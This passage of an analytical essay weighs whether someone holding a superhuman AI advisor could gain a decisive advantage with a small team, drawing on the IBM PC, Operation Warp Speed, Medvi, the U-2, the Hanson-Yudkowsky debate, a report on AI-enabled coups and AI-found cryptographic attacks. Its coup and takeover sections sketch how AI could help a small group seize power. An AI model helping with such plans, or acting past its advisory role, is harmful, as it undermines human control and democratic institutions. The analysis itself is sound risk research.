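A dozen people with a sponsor and permission to buy outside the company got IBM, a very large and slow firm, into a new market in a year, which is encouraging for the holder of an advisor. The worry is that using standard parts, which protects a buyer from being exploited by a supplier, also makes the product easy to copy. An advisor would probably have told IBM to buy the operating system outright, or at least to insist on exclusive rights for some years, but it could not have stopped Compaq from studying a machine that was on sale in shops.

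How much this matters depends on the plan. IBM wanted to sell computers for decades, so a ten-month lead was not much use to it. Someone who wants a decisive strategic advantage might need only ten months, if they can finish the plan in that time and rivals can't see the product until then. Otherwise, rivals can assemble the same thing from the open market without needing an advisor to tell them that it works.

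### Operation Warp Speed

Some products are too difficult to assemble from parts, so a buyer has to pay an organisation that already knows how to make them. The American government did this with Covid-19 vaccines. On 15 May 2020 it announced Operation Warp Speed, a joint effort of the health and defence departments under Moncef Slaoui, a former head of vaccines at the drug company GSK, and General Gustave Perna, who ran logistics. A July organisation chart obtained by the medical news site STAT showed about 90 leaders, roughly 60 of them from the military. More people worked under them, but the office was tiny compared with its suppliers, of which Pfizer alone had more than 75,000 employees.

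A drug company normally waits for trial results before spending heavily on production, because a failed trial would leave it with a useless factory. Warp Speed paid firms to start manufacturing during the trials, and the government accepted the risk that it would have to throw the doses away.

It also bet on several vaccines at once. It chose six, two for each of three technologies, so that one bad idea could not ruin the programme. These were its main commitments up to August 2020, including money for development and for the first doses:

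| Company | Commitment | Outcome in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Moderna | About $2.5 billion | Emergency authorisation on 18 December 2020 |
| Pfizer, with BioNTech | $1.95 billion, for doses only | Emergency authorisation on 11 December 2020 |
| Johnson & Johnson | About $1.5 billion | Emergency authorisation on 27 February 2021 |
| AstraZeneca | Up to $1.2 billion | Never authorised |
| Novavax | $1.6 billion | Emergency authorisation in July 2022 |
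| Sanofi and GSK | Up to $2.1 billion | Never authorised |

The six commitments total just under $11 billion. Later orders, other supplies and distribution brought the operation's budget to about $18 billion by the end of 2020.

Two vaccines were ready seven months after the announcement, whereas new vaccines had usually taken years. Supply fell short of the original target of 300 million doses by January 2021. The Government Accountability Office found that manufacturers had released 63.7 million by the end of that month. Still, no small team could have made that many itself.

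Warp Speed's share of the credit is debatable. Pfizer took no government money for development, though it had an order for 100 million doses if the vaccine worked, and both early successes drew on years of previous research. The office also had powers that a private buyer lacks, such as the right to put vaccine makers' orders for materials ahead of other customers'. Its clearest contribution was probably to offer so much money for products that might not work, which few private buyers could have done.

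An advisor could have improved on this in at least two ways. If the office had known in advance which two vaccines would never be authorised in the United States, it could have spent the money for them, up to $3.3 billion, on more capacity for Pfizer and Moderna. The advisor might also have caught problems in the supply chain. Johnson & Johnson used another contractor's factory in Baltimore, owned by Emergent BioSolutions, where a mix-up with ingredients for AstraZeneca's vaccine ruined about 15 million doses in early 2021. But the government, which also had a contract with Emergent, already had plenty of warning that the plant had difficulties, and even a perfect warning would have helped only if someone had gone there and acted on it.

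### A company with two employees

Warp Speed had US government funding, but Matthew Gallagher started Medvi, a Los Angeles company that sells weight-loss drugs online, with $20,000 and more than a dozen AI tools. The Star's *How AI helped 1 man (and his brother) build a US$1.8 billion* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article, reports that Medvi opened in September 2024 and had $401 million in sales in 2025, its first full year. Its net profit was $65 million, or 16.2% of sales. The only employee besides Gallagher is his younger brother, Elliot.

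The Times checked Medvi's revenue and profit figures against the company's financial records. Some outsiders still found the figures hard to believe, and one accountant called for a proper audit. But a former marketing contractor that was suing Medvi, and so had no reason to flatter it, told a court that its work alone had brought in tens of millions of dollars a month. The figures for 2025 are therefore probably about right. The widely repeated $1.8 billion is a projection of sales for 2026.

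Medvi's contractors and tools do nearly everything that a visitor to a health company would expect to see:

| Work | Who does it |
|---|---|
| Doctors, pharmacies, shipping and legal compliance | Two telehealth platforms, CareValidate and OpenLoop Health |
| Customer service | A chatbot, with the platforms' services taking calls |
| Software | AI tools and two engineers on contract |
| Advertising | AI-generated text, images and video, media agencies, and affiliates who earn a fee for each customer |
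| Law and accounts | A law firm and an accounting firm |

Hims & Hers, an older competitor, had 2,442 employees and $2.4 billion in revenue in 2025, or about $1 million per employee. Medvi's figure is about $200 million if both brothers count as employees. The comparison exaggerates what AI did, because Medvi's doctors, pharmacists and packers are on other companies' payrolls, and its largest expense is the fees it pays to the platforms. A company's headcount depends on where Coase's boundary lies, so it doesn't measure how many people the work takes. Medvi also doesn't test advice alone, since its AI answered customers and produced the advertisements itself. But it is good evidence that someone with little money and no organisation can now hire other companies to do most of a company's work.

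Medvi quickly ran into regulatory trouble. It sells compounded drugs, which are copies that a pharmacy mixes itself. US law allows them mainly during a shortage of the original or for a patient with a particular need, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had declared both relevant shortages over by February 2025. *The New York Times spotlighted MEDVi* (Buntz, 2026) describes a warning letter that the FDA sent the company on 20 February 2026. The FDA objected that a Medvi website falsely suggested the company compounded the drugs itself and made other claims that implied official approval. Medvi replied that the site belonged to an affiliate marketing agency and that Medvi had never received a letter from the FDA, although the letter was addressed to "MEDVi, LLC".

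Buntz also found more than 5,000 active advertisements for Medvi on Meta's platforms, many in the names of apparently invented doctors, including a "Professor Albust Dongledore". Medvi again attributed the ads to its affiliates. In June 2026, Bloomberg Government's *FDA Warns Companies Over Misleading Claims of GLP-1 Copycats* (2026) reported that the FDA had sent 25 more warning letters to telehealth firms.

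Contractors can get a firm into trouble without its owner noticing, and a company of two people has nobody to monitor them. OpenLoop, which Medvi relied on for its doctors and pharmacies, suffered a data breach in January 2026, and the intruder claimed to have taken the records of about 1.6 million patients. A customer who bought tirzepatide tablets through Medvi called them worthless. In a lawsuit over the tablets, OpenLoop's lawyers described Medvi as a separate business that controlled its own marketing. An advisor that read every advertisement and security report would help, if the contractors let it see them.

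Keeler (2026), in *The MEDVi Files*, uses court filings to describe a dispute of the kind Williamson wrote about. In September 2024, Medvi hired a Canadian firm called The Offer to find customers, and paid every invoice for about a year. To do this work, The Offer had to know where Medvi's customers came from and what each one cost to attract. In August 2025 a direct competitor, Remedy Meds, bought The Offer's business, including this information. Medvi stopped working with the firm and refused to pay the last two invoices, which came to $1,061,535. Gallagher told the court that Medvi had the money but chose not to pay. In March 2026 the judge let The Offer secure the debt against the assets of both Medvi and Gallagher, who had personally guaranteed it.

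A careful advisor would have added a clause to cover a competitor buying The Offer. The clause could have ended the contract and barred the new owner from using the data. But Remedy Meds would still have known what it had learned, and Medvi would have had to prove in court that the company was using it.

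## The case that small teams depend on large institutions

Medvi needs only two people because doctors, pharmacies and shipping firms were already operating and could take another customer. IBM's dozen engineers could buy a processor because Intel had spent years learning to make them. People who think small teams depend on large institutions consider these cases typical. They expect someone who copies only the team to get little, because most of the team's capability comes from other organizations.

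The best-known version of the argument comes from a 2008 blog debate between Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky about whether one AI could improve itself so quickly that it outran the rest of the world. MIRI later published the posts as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). Hanson repeatedly asked whether a small group with a remarkable tool can get far ahead of everyone else. The holder of a superhuman advisor faces the same question, although neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky was discussing an AI that only gives advice.

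### UberTool

Hanson imagined a company, UberTool Corp, that has found a set of tools that can be used to improve one another, as when engineers use better computers to design better computers. UberTool plans to spend millions on improving these tools together. It may sell a few minor patents, but it plans to keep the main improvements for its own toolmakers until its costs are low enough for it to enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked readers to imagine that they were venture capitalists and to consider what would convince them that UberTool had even a tiny chance of success, which might be enough to justify investing because the prize is so large.

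He thought it would take a great deal, because such bursts of mutual improvement usually run out quickly. By his count, no more than three in human history have substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy. Yudkowsky answered that the company would have to be doing something as important as inventing brains or industry.

A superhuman advisor is a better candidate than most things a venture capitalist sees. Its holder could ask it how to build a better lathe, use the lathe to make a better measuring instrument, and give the advisor the new measurements.

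### Engelbart's team

Hanson's real-world example is Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse. In 1962 Engelbart published a plan for using computers to help people think. He expected this to help the people who improved computers too. He then led a skilled team that built much of what he had described. In 1968 he showed a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco a system with a mouse, hypertext, email and video conferencing. Few people had foreseen so much of the future of computing. In the early 1970s he lost most of his funding, and the team dispersed without displacing anybody.

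Hanson doubted that Engelbart would have done much better if he had travelled forward in time and seen a demonstration of modern software. He argued that most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones, and that the small ones usually accumulate among a large community of people who build and use the tools.

The trip through time is close to what an advisor offers, so this is a serious problem for its holder. Unlike Engelbart, the holder can ask follow-up questions, thousands of them if necessary, and the advisor can work out many small insights in advance. Other insights depend on facts that nobody has recorded yet, such as which button nurses press by mistake at the end of a night shift. Somebody has to put the tool in front of the nurses to find out, and a company with many customers will find out sooner than a team with none. This probably matters more for office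 software than for a spy plane with a few pilots.

Engelbart's team is also a weak test because, as Hanson acknowledged, Engelbart never suggested that it could take over the world. Its failure to do so is little evidence about a team that tried. Hanson accepted that small teams had sometimes gained great power suddenly, but he could not recall one that had done it by improving its own tools.

Yudkowsky agreed that Engelbart would have failed at UberTool's plan, and gave two reasons. First, Engelbart's computers helped with the visible part of the work, such as cutting and pasting text, but people still did the hard thinking in their heads. If he overestimated the visible part tenfold, an apparent 20% improvement would really have been 2%. Second, most of the technology his team used came from elsewhere. If a group makes only 1% of the progress it uses, a 50% improvement in its own work raises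 the total by 0.5%.

The same calculation works for an advisor. Let a be the share of the progress a group uses that it makes itself, and let g be the factor by which the advisor multiplies the group's own output. The group's total progress then grows by a factor of

1 − a + ag

| Share the group makes itself | Own output × 1.5 | Own output × 10 | Own output × 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.005 | 1.09 | 1.99 |
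| 10% | 1.05 | 1.9 | 10.9 |
| 50% | 1.25 | 5.5 | 50.5 |

A team that makes 1% of what it uses needs an advisor that multiplies its output by 100 to double its pace. A team that makes half of what it uses would go about fifty times as fast with the same advisor. The formula tends to overstate the gain, because it assumes that a surplus of one kind of progress can make up for a shortage of another. A hundred excellent circuit designs can't replace a missing chip factory, and in such cases Amdahl's formula gives a better estimate.

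### Dreams of Autarky

Hanson had been making a broader version of this argument for years. In *Dreams of Autarky* (Hanson, 1999), he accused futurists of expecting too much autarky, or self-sufficiency without trade. He suspected that they unconsciously pictured the future as a small, self-sufficient tribe because people had lived in such tribes for most of their history.

Space colonies were one of Hanson's examples. Because moving goods to and from orbit costs so much, a colony would have to make nearly everything itself. A self-sufficient colony in Antarctica would be easier to found, and hardly anyone wants to found one. Another example was the nanofactory, a hypothetical machine the size of a refrigerator that could build almost any product atom by atom from a design and a few chemicals. By his figures, manufacturing took about 15% of American output at the time, but the physical equipment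 for it took only about 5%. Control over atoms would make the equipment cheap. Making the rest cheap would mean automating quality control, waste management and error correction, which required much better AI than anyone had.

Hanson granted that small isolated groups were becoming more capable, but so were small groups that traded, which "remain far more capable". He argued that a group could take over the world on its own only if it could make progress in its field without anyone else's advances, and if that progress was enough to overpower everyone else. He knew of no technology that met both conditions. He doubted that people would find self-sufficiency worthwhile, though he did not think it was physically impossible.

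If groups that trade do better, then a small team should trade, so this argument supports using contractors and markets almost as much as it hurts the case for a lone team. The argument counts mainly against a team that cannot trade freely, because the team is hiding or because others refuse to deal with it. Trade also makes it harder to get far ahead. Hanson included interdependence in a list of what decides how far the best competitor beats the rest, because a winner's suppliers share in its gains. Intel and Microsoft, for example, shared in the gains from the IBM PC.

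### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky accepted much of this as a description of the present. Someone like Engelbart, who writes better software, still has to get chips from Intel and electricity from the power company, and cannot improve either. But Yudkowsky thought this dependence came from the technology in use, and that a group could escape it once its technology made its own inputs.

Yudkowsky explained this with two thought experiments. In one, somebody sends a modern computer back to 1950, with its software but without any record of later science or history. He guessed that no recipient, not even the Soviet Union, could use it to take over the world, because the computing industry relies on a supply chain of chip factories. In the other, somebody receives a nanofactory from the future, with a library of designs that includes fusion generators and surveillance bacteria. He thought this person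 might be able to take over the world. The nanofactory can copy itself and make solar cells for power, so its owner would not fail for lack of factories, but could still fail by being too slow to develop new designs or use the existing ones.

The holder of an advisor is somewhere between the two and has the library but no nanofactory. An advisor would be more useful in 1950 than Yudkowsky's computer, since it could explain to engineers how to build a chip factory. They would need very pure silicon, precise lenses, machines to work with both, and other machines to make those machines. Each stage would have to wait for the one before. With good advice, the engineers would surely finish sooner than their real counterparts did, but they would still need a large industry, as Hanson would expect.

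Yudkowsky qualified his argument in several ways. A machine might make 90% or even 99% of its own parts and still need one expensive chip from somebody else. If 25 countries were working towards self-copying machines, they would probably get there gradually, and no country would suddenly become the only one to have them. A group with such machines and a week's lead would also need weapons or some other way to govern, which would take a lot of engineering. He expected debugging to be especially hard. Eric Drexler, who popularised nanotechnology, had assumed that broken parts fail visibly, at once and without side effects, and Yudkowsky thought this too optimistic. A superhuman advisor ought to be very good at debugging, so its holder would have less trouble with it than the groups Yudkowsky had in mind.

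He worried more about races between rivals. The more of its supply chain a group has in-house, the more it can do with a small lead. A laboratory that invents a 50% better battery today needs a new factory to make it, so its rivals have time to react. If everyone could rebuild their equipment in minutes, the same discovery could start a military crisis.

Hanson replied that automation does not have to make anyone self-sufficient, because different groups could each automate one part of production and ship the results to one another. Yudkowsky pointed out that computers didn't work like that, because a typical machine did its own hard calculations instead of sending them to distant specialised processors. This was a good example in 2008, but it is a poor one now because chatbots send users' questions to data centres full of specialised chips.

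They also disagreed about what counts as a small group. Hanson said that the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, was probably the largest isolated research project in history relative to world output, and that even it used only a small fraction of that output. Carl Shulman, who wrote guest posts for the debate, answered that it had employed a large share of the world's best scientists in the relevant fields. Shulman is right that a group can cost little relative to world output and still have most of the people who matter. An advisor could give its holder a similar concentration of expertise. But the American government backed the Manhattan Project, so it is not a good example of a group managing without a large institution.

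### Who predicted better

The debate is old enough for us to check some of its forecasts. People who have gone back to it disagree about who predicted better, partly because neither man made many predictions that are easy to judge right or wrong.

Yudkowsky did better on what kind of AI would come first. Hanson saw promise in Cyc, a project whose staff typed in common knowledge as logical statements. He thought software copies of human brains were slightly more likely than not to arrive before AI that people had programmed. Yudkowsky was right to have no faith in Cyc and to expect AI before brain copies.

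Hanson did better than Yudkowsky on the forecasts relevant to whether small teams depend on large institutions. Yudkowsky thought that algorithms mattered much more than computing power, and guessed that a desktop computer from 2008 could probably run a mind about as clever as a person's. Better algorithms have contributed a great deal since then, but AI companies have also needed enormous numbers of chips. Yudkowsky also expected AI projects to have trouble sharing improvements because their systems were so different, while Hanson expected the designs to converge, as they have in most industries. The designs did converge, largely on the transformer, which Google researchers published in 2017. A method that works in one system now often works in others.

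The evidence is more mixed on how much an AI needs to learn from people. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero reached a superhuman level at Go without studying any human games, which favours Yudkowsky. But language models, which are far more general, learned from a large part of everything people have written. So the builders of today's AI have depended on chip factories, one another's ideas and the writing of millions of people. That is good evidence for Hanson's view of how AI gets built, but weaker evidence about what a small team could do with a superhuman advisor that already exists. Nobody has built the nanofactory that would test Yudkowsky's reply.

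Some people still expect a small team to build superhuman AI by itself. *Foom & Doom 1*, a recent essay, argues that the human brain proves there is a fairly simple method of producing general intelligence, and that language models lack it. The essay guesses that once researchers find the method and it begins to look impressive, superintelligence would take only 0 to 30 more person-years of work. It also suggests that one gaming graphics card might be enough to train a human-level system. The essay acknowledges that the great majority of AI safety researchers disagree, and recent progress in language models makes its premise harder to defend. If it is right, though, the holder would be one of many, since the essay also expects tens of thousands of groups around the world to be able to train such a system once the method is known.

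### What the U-2 borrowed

The U-2 is the best case for small teams, because 81 people at Lockheed took it to a first flight in about eight months. That makes it a fair test of whether small teams depend on large institutions. Pedlow and Welzenbach describe what the project got from outside Lockheed's Skunk Works. The last column of the table is a judgement about what a superhuman advisor could have replaced.

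| What the project needed | Where it came from | What advice could have replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | President Eisenhower | Nothing, though a good argument helped to win it |
| Money | A CIA reserve fund | Nothing |
| Engines | Pratt & Whitney, out of Air Force orders | Some of the work of fixing them |
| Engineers | Other Lockheed projects | Much of their design work |
| Pilots | Air Force selection and training | Some of the instruction |
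| Cameras | Hycon, Perkin-Elmer and James Baker of Harvard | The lens design, but not the grinding |
| Pressure suits | The David Clark Company, with two Air Force doctors advising | The design |
| Fuel | Shell | The formula |

The U-2 was hard to get approved even though the plan was excellent. Allen Dulles, the director of the CIA, did not want the project because he thought his agency should gather intelligence through human agents. Land and Killian could go over his head only because they served on a panel Eisenhower had commissioned, and an outsider with the same plan would have had to persuade Dulles.

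On 3 December 1954, Bissell asked a meeting at the Pentagon who would pay for the airframes. Nobody answered, and everyone looked at him. The CIA could pay because a 1949 law let its director, alone among government employees, commit federal money without vouchers. Dulles, the director, still needed the President's permission to use the reserve fund.

The U-2's engines show the dependence most clearly. The plane used the J57, which also powered the B-52 bomber, and the Air Force agreed to hand over some of its own because a separate order might have given the project away. But Pratt & Whitney had already promised the Air Force its entire output for the next year. Colonel Leo Geary, an Air Force officer on the project, got a colleague in the service's Materiel Command to help him divert engines from a shipment meant for Boeing's tankers. The first U-2s still had to use a heavier version that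 had 2,800 pounds less thrust and kept cutting out at high altitude, because the Air Force needed all the better engines for another reconnaissance aircraft. More money would hardly have helped, because there were no engines left to buy.

Once the U-2 was ready, the Air Force also provided weather reports, plotted the missions and supported the flights. Bissell later said the Air Force had supplied about half the government staff and held "49 percent of the common stock".

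Shell's fuel for the U-2 needed petroleum by-products that normally went into Flit, its fly spray, and making enough of the fuel caused a nationwide shortage of Flit. An advisor might have found an ingredient that was easier to spare.

The camera work came closest to having the help of a superhuman advisor. James Baker wrote programs that traced rays of light through a lens, and ran them on an IBM machine at Boston University. For his most powerful camera, the programs finished calculations in 16 days that would once have taken years. Hycon then had to build the camera, which did not fly until January 1957. The engineers shelved it because the aircraft's vibration made it too hard to aim. A better advisor would probably have allowed for the vibration, but the camera would still have had to wait for Hycon to build it.

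Advice could therefore have replaced much of the knowledge that the project borrowed, but few of the physical things. This only partly counts against small teams, because a rich private buyer could probably have ordered the cameras, suits and fuel from the same firms. Such a buyer still could not have obtained a presidential decision or moved ahead of the Air Force in the queue for engines.

Depending on the Air Force did not make the project slow either. The Air Force had not wanted Johnson's aircraft, but it supplied engines and training once Eisenhower told it to help. A team can apparently use a large institution's resources without following its procedures if somebody with authority over the institution orders it to help. Without such a person, the holder of an advisor would be in the same position as Johnson in the summer of 1954, when the Air Force had rejected his very good design.

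## The case that advice is not enough without AI workers

Eisenhower could order the Air Force to help with the U-2, but he needed other people to build its engines and fly it, and any of them could have refused, resigned or talked to a newspaper. Some people think this dependence on other people is the real limit on the holder of a superhuman advisor. Small teams, contractors and suppliers all consist of people, so using them changes who does the work but doesn't remove the need for human workers. On this view, only AI that does the work itself would remove that need.

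### Why rulers need other people

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar make the fullest version of this argument in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report on how a small group, or even one person, could use AI to seize control of a country. They start by observing that even dictators depend on soldiers, officials and workers. This spreads power through society regardless of the constitution, because a ruler who loses the cooperation of enough people can no longer get anything done.

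A leader who relies on human soldiers and officials has to earn their loyalty and then keep it. AI that could do their work would change this, because whoever controls its training could make it loyal to one person from the start. After taking power, the leader could even replace the allies who had helped with AI.

In AXRP's podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson describes a coup in Ghana. The officers who took power eventually handed it back to a more democratic government because so many parts of society were unhappy with how they governed. They needed other people's cooperation to keep the country running, and Davidson thinks sufficiently powerful AI could have replaced those who refused. He also thinks a president of the United States would get very little help with a coup from today's soldiers, because they are strongly committed to the Constitution, whereas robots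 would have whatever commitments somebody had programmed into them.

The argument assumes much more than a superhuman advisor. Forethought has in mind AI that does physical as well as mental work, including controlling robots that can fully replace soldiers and manual labourers. If AI became as efficient as the human brain, companies could probably afford to run millions or billions of copies by 2030, each working all 8,760 hours of the year, compared with about 1,800 for an average American worker. In terms of Amdahl's formula, such a workforce would also speed up the part of a project that advice does not.

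An advisor supplies no labour, so its holder would still need officials, soldiers and builders willing to do the work.

### What advice alone could do for a coup

Forethought does treat exclusive access to superhuman planning as a danger in its own right. A few people with much better strategic advice than everyone else could use it to run campaigns, choose allies and find weak points in the law.

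Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, asked Davidson whether a head of state could manage with only a loyal AI workforce or only special access to AI for planning. Davidson thought that loyal AI throughout the government and the army could be enough, since someone who commands a robot army hardly needs a brilliant strategy. He found the case of a leader with exclusive access to planning AI but no loyal AI workforce "a lot less clear".

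He thought the leader's most obvious move would be to ask the AI how to get the workforce. The AI could suggest a political strategy for putting loyal systems into the army and check whether they were loyal. The only other route he described was for superintelligent AI to design powerful weapons and for a group of automated factories to build them quickly. He said this depended on the more science-fictional claims about superintelligence. The automated factories are also AI workers of a kind, so on both routes the advice succeeds through AI labour.

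This is good support for the view that advice is not enough, and it comes from someone who takes the danger of superhuman planning seriously. But a coup may need fewer willing people than the argument suggests. Forethought notes that coups have succeeded with a few battalions when those battalions could keep other forces from intervening. Drawing on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, Davidson explained that soldiers do not want to fight one another, so they tend to side with whoever they expect to win. If a minority can convince the rest that the coup has already succeeded, it may win even though most soldiers dislike the coup.

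So the plotters need most soldiers only to stay out of the way, and whether they do depends on what they believe. Advice might help the plotters a great deal in shaping those beliefs. Davidson mentioned studies in which AI came close to the most persuasive humans, though he could not recall their details. A superhuman advisor would also, by definition, be skilled at strategic planning, which Davidson expected AI to learn later than coding or mathematics because political plans, unlike programs, can't be checked quickly. But the advisor's holder would still have to find the first few battalions, probably more than a thousand people, before anyone had reason to expect success.

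The argument also covers two needs, labour and consent, and plans differ in how much of each they require. Making a vaccine takes a lot of labour, but few people object to it, so money can buy most of what the holder lacks. A coup may take less labour, but almost everyone who understood it would object. Splitting the work among suppliers helps only while each supplier's part looks innocent. Forethought's argument is therefore strongest for plans that most people would resist if they understood them, which would include many plans for a decisive strategic advantage. For a vaccine or a power station, the holder is more likely to run short of trained workers than of loyal ones.

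### When the answer is the finished product

The argument so far has been about answers that people then carry out. The best objection to the whole argument is that some answers need hardly any carrying out. Someone who asks an advisor for a computer program can get the program itself. The advisor has only answered a question, even though a company would pay programmers to write the same program and call their work labour.

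The amount of work left over depends on what the holder asked for:

| Answer | What people still have to do |
|---|---|
| A mathematical proof | Check it, unless a computer can |
| A computer program | Test it, install it and keep it running |
| A design file for a machine part | Find a machine and the right metal, make the part and measure it |
| Instructions for an experiment | Do the experiment, perhaps many times |
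| A plan for reorganising a ministry | Nearly everything |

At the top of the table, it makes little difference whether we call the AI an advisor or a worker. The holder could ask for software that answers customers, pays invoices or controls factory machines, and that software would be an AI worker that can keep running after the advisor has finished. Bostrom's remark that an oracle can explain how to build a genie applies much more strongly to such software than to robots, because the building may consist of copying a file and renting some computers. If the advisor will write such programs, only the holder's caution limits it to giving advice.

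How widely this objection applies depends on how much of the world's work is digital. Forethought cites an estimate that knowledge workers are around 20 to 30% of the global labour force, though they earn significantly more than manual workers. Even if an advisor could replace all of them, at least 70% of workers would still be doing work that can't be delivered as a file. Many knowledge workers also spend their days in meetings, inspections and negotiations, so the share of work that ends in a file must be lower still.

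### An attack on a signature scheme

Cryptography is a nearly ideal case for the objection, because an attack on a code consists of mathematics and software. HAWK was a candidate for a new American standard for digital signatures, which let a computer check that a message or website is genuine. Its designers meant it to withstand quantum computers, and it had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described an attack on HAWK that the company's model Claude Mythos Preview had found with one researcher. Finding, developing and verifying the attack took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000 in computing.

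The attack cut HAWK's effective key size in half. For the smallest version, the expected work of recovering a secret key fell by a factor of about 67 million, from 2^64 operations to 2^38. Larger keys are still impractical to attack, but doubling the keys to make up for the loss would remove much of HAWK's appeal. The model's answer was enough to end HAWK's candidacy without anyone having to build anything. Its designers withdrew it the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (September 2026).

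The researcher knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert in lattices, the mathematical structures that HAWK uses. Most of the human help was project management, such as advice on how to keep track of ideas. Several copies of the model read the literature, wrote code and ran experiments. One copy rejected the crucial idea as infeasible, and another found a way to make it work.

This was labour by any ordinary standard, but the model did it inside a closed computing environment and produced an explanation and some code. A superhuman advisor that could run calculations before replying could have produced the same thing without acting on the outside world.

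Anthropic reported a second result that shows where people are still needed. The Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) is the most widely used cipher of its type, and cryptographers often study weakened versions of it. The model found an attack 200 to 800 times as fast as the previous best on a version with seven rounds of scrambling instead of ten. At first, the model replied that nothing easy was left to find. The researcher then sent it a few short messages, mainly to insist on new ideas, and the model produced the attack in about a week.

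Two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that the AES attack was correct. They were not cryptographers and had to learn much of the field first. They could run the HAWK attack and see whether it recovered the key, but the AES attack needs far too much data for anyone to run. A holder who receives a program can often test it in an afternoon. If the answer is a long argument about something nobody can try, the holder needs experts to check it, though they don't have to be as good as the advisor. Anthropic expects this kind of checking to become a bottleneck in cryptography.

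### Advice to office workers

The HAWK researcher mostly let the model work on its own. More often, people do the job themselves and ask AI for help. *The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues, 2026) tested this arrangement at Procter & Gamble. Between May and July 2024, 791 employees took part in one-day online workshops, where each person or pair had to propose a solution to a real problem from their own part of the business, such as baby care or oral care.

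The researchers randomly assigned people to work alone or in pairs, with or without a tool built on OpenAI's GPT-4. Each pair had one member from research and development and one from the commercial side. Human experts then graded the proposals without knowing who had used AI. These are the average gains in quality over people who worked alone without AI, in standard deviations:

| | Without AI | With AI |
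|---|---|---|
| One person | 0 | 0.37 |
| Two people | 0.24 | 0.39 |

The difference between 0.37 and 0.24 could easily be chance, so the safest conclusion is that one person with AI matched a pair without it. A person who already had AI gained almost nothing from a human partner. A company that wants the most good proposals should therefore split up its pairs, since two people working separately with AI would write two proposals, each nearly as good as the one they would write together.

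AI also seems to have made up for missing experience. Among employees who did not regularly develop products, individuals with AI scored 0.32 higher than individuals without it, while pairs without AI scored only 0.02 higher than individuals without it. Without AI, researchers tended to suggest technical solutions and commercial staff tended to suggest commercial ones, but this difference disappeared among individuals who used AI. This fits the earlier argument that an advisor could supply a small team with expertise it lacks. GPT-4 was far weaker than the models of late 2026, let alone a superhuman advisor.

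But the graders may have been impressed by the extra detail in the AI-assisted work, since people working alone wrote about 886 words with AI and about 381 without it. Participants also had to choose the best of their own five ideas. Pairs without AI got this right about half the time, and people with AI only about 37% of the time. The ideas chosen by people with AI were still better on average, because they had better ideas to choose from. An advisor could also rank the ideas, but someone at the company would still have to decide whether to fund the top-ranked one.

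This experiment tested advice only in the early stages of a project. The participants wrote proposals but did not make any products. Procter & Gamble has roughly 7,000 people in research and development, and the best proposals still had to go through the rest of the company.

### Advice in the laboratory

The results look different for hands-on work. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading AI models of mid-2025. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed a core set of laboratory tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that was not statistically significant.

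Nine successes are too few to rule out a moderate benefit, and the models are now well over a year old, so the trial is weak evidence about a superhuman advisor. Still, its result contrasts sharply with that of *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), in which access to AI raised novices' accuracy on computer-based biology tasks from about 5% to over 17%.

The two studies used different people and tasks, so the comparison is rough. But the results are what we would expect if the value of an answer depends on how much work remains. A correct answer completes a test on a screen, while at a laboratory bench a person still has to understand the answer and carry it out.

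### AI that does the job itself

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests whether AI can complete freelance projects without a person's help. It uses 240 projects that freelancers had already completed, in fields such as architecture, product design, video and data analysis. Half of them had taken a person more than 11.5 hours, and some had taken over 100. The AI receives the client's brief and accompanying files, and has to return the finished work. Human evaluators compare this work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. A project counts as a success only if the AI's version is at least as good as the freelancer's.

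In October 2025, the best AI agent succeeded on 2.5% of Mazeika and colleagues' projects. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, and about 21% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. On the 230 projects that Mazeika and colleagues keep private for testing, the best result rose from about six projects to 95 in thirteen months.

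The studies measure quite different things:

| Result | Advice or labour | Who or what finished the task |
|---|---|---|
| Procter & Gamble: one person with AI matched two without | Advice | Employees, who wrote proposals |
| Computer-based biology: accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17% | Advice | Novices, who submitted answers |
| Laboratory biology: 5.2% with AI, 6.6% without | Advice | Novices, who did the tasks by hand |
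| HAWK: key strength halved in 60 hours | Mostly labour | The AI, with one researcher guiding it |
| Remote Labor Index: from 2.5% to 41.3% | Labour | The AI |

The index measures labour, but every project in it starts with a brief and ends with delivered files, much like a question and its answer. An advisor that could reply with a video or an architect's model could do any of these projects just by answering. The rise to 41.3% is therefore strong evidence for the objection that answers can be finished products. It suggests that AI is quickly becoming able to deliver ordinary commercial work as answers, as well as the occasional mathematical discovery.

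Mazeika and colleagues deliberately excluded physical work, projects that require dealing with people, and work whose results take time to appear, so the index is no evidence about the rest of the economy. Even a score of 100% would not show whether an AI could run a building site. There were good practical reasons for these exclusions, since a benchmark needs tasks that evaluators can judge from files, but advice and labour differ most in the kinds of work that were left out.

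Even in digital work, a success rate of 41.3% would leave people with plenty to do. If a plan needs ten such projects, AI would do about four acceptably, and somebody would have to find out which four and get the others redone. A superhuman advisor might be good at this, because it could inspect cheaper AI workers' output and write better instructions for the next attempt.

### Hiring AI workers

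The holder of an advisor could use AI workers without owning them, because AI companies sell access to them. Two brothers already run Medvi, a large business, with bought AI tools and contractors, and someone with better plans could presumably do more. AI workers are already available, though not yet reliable, for plans that consist mostly of software, design and text, so the argument that such plans have to wait for them is now weak.

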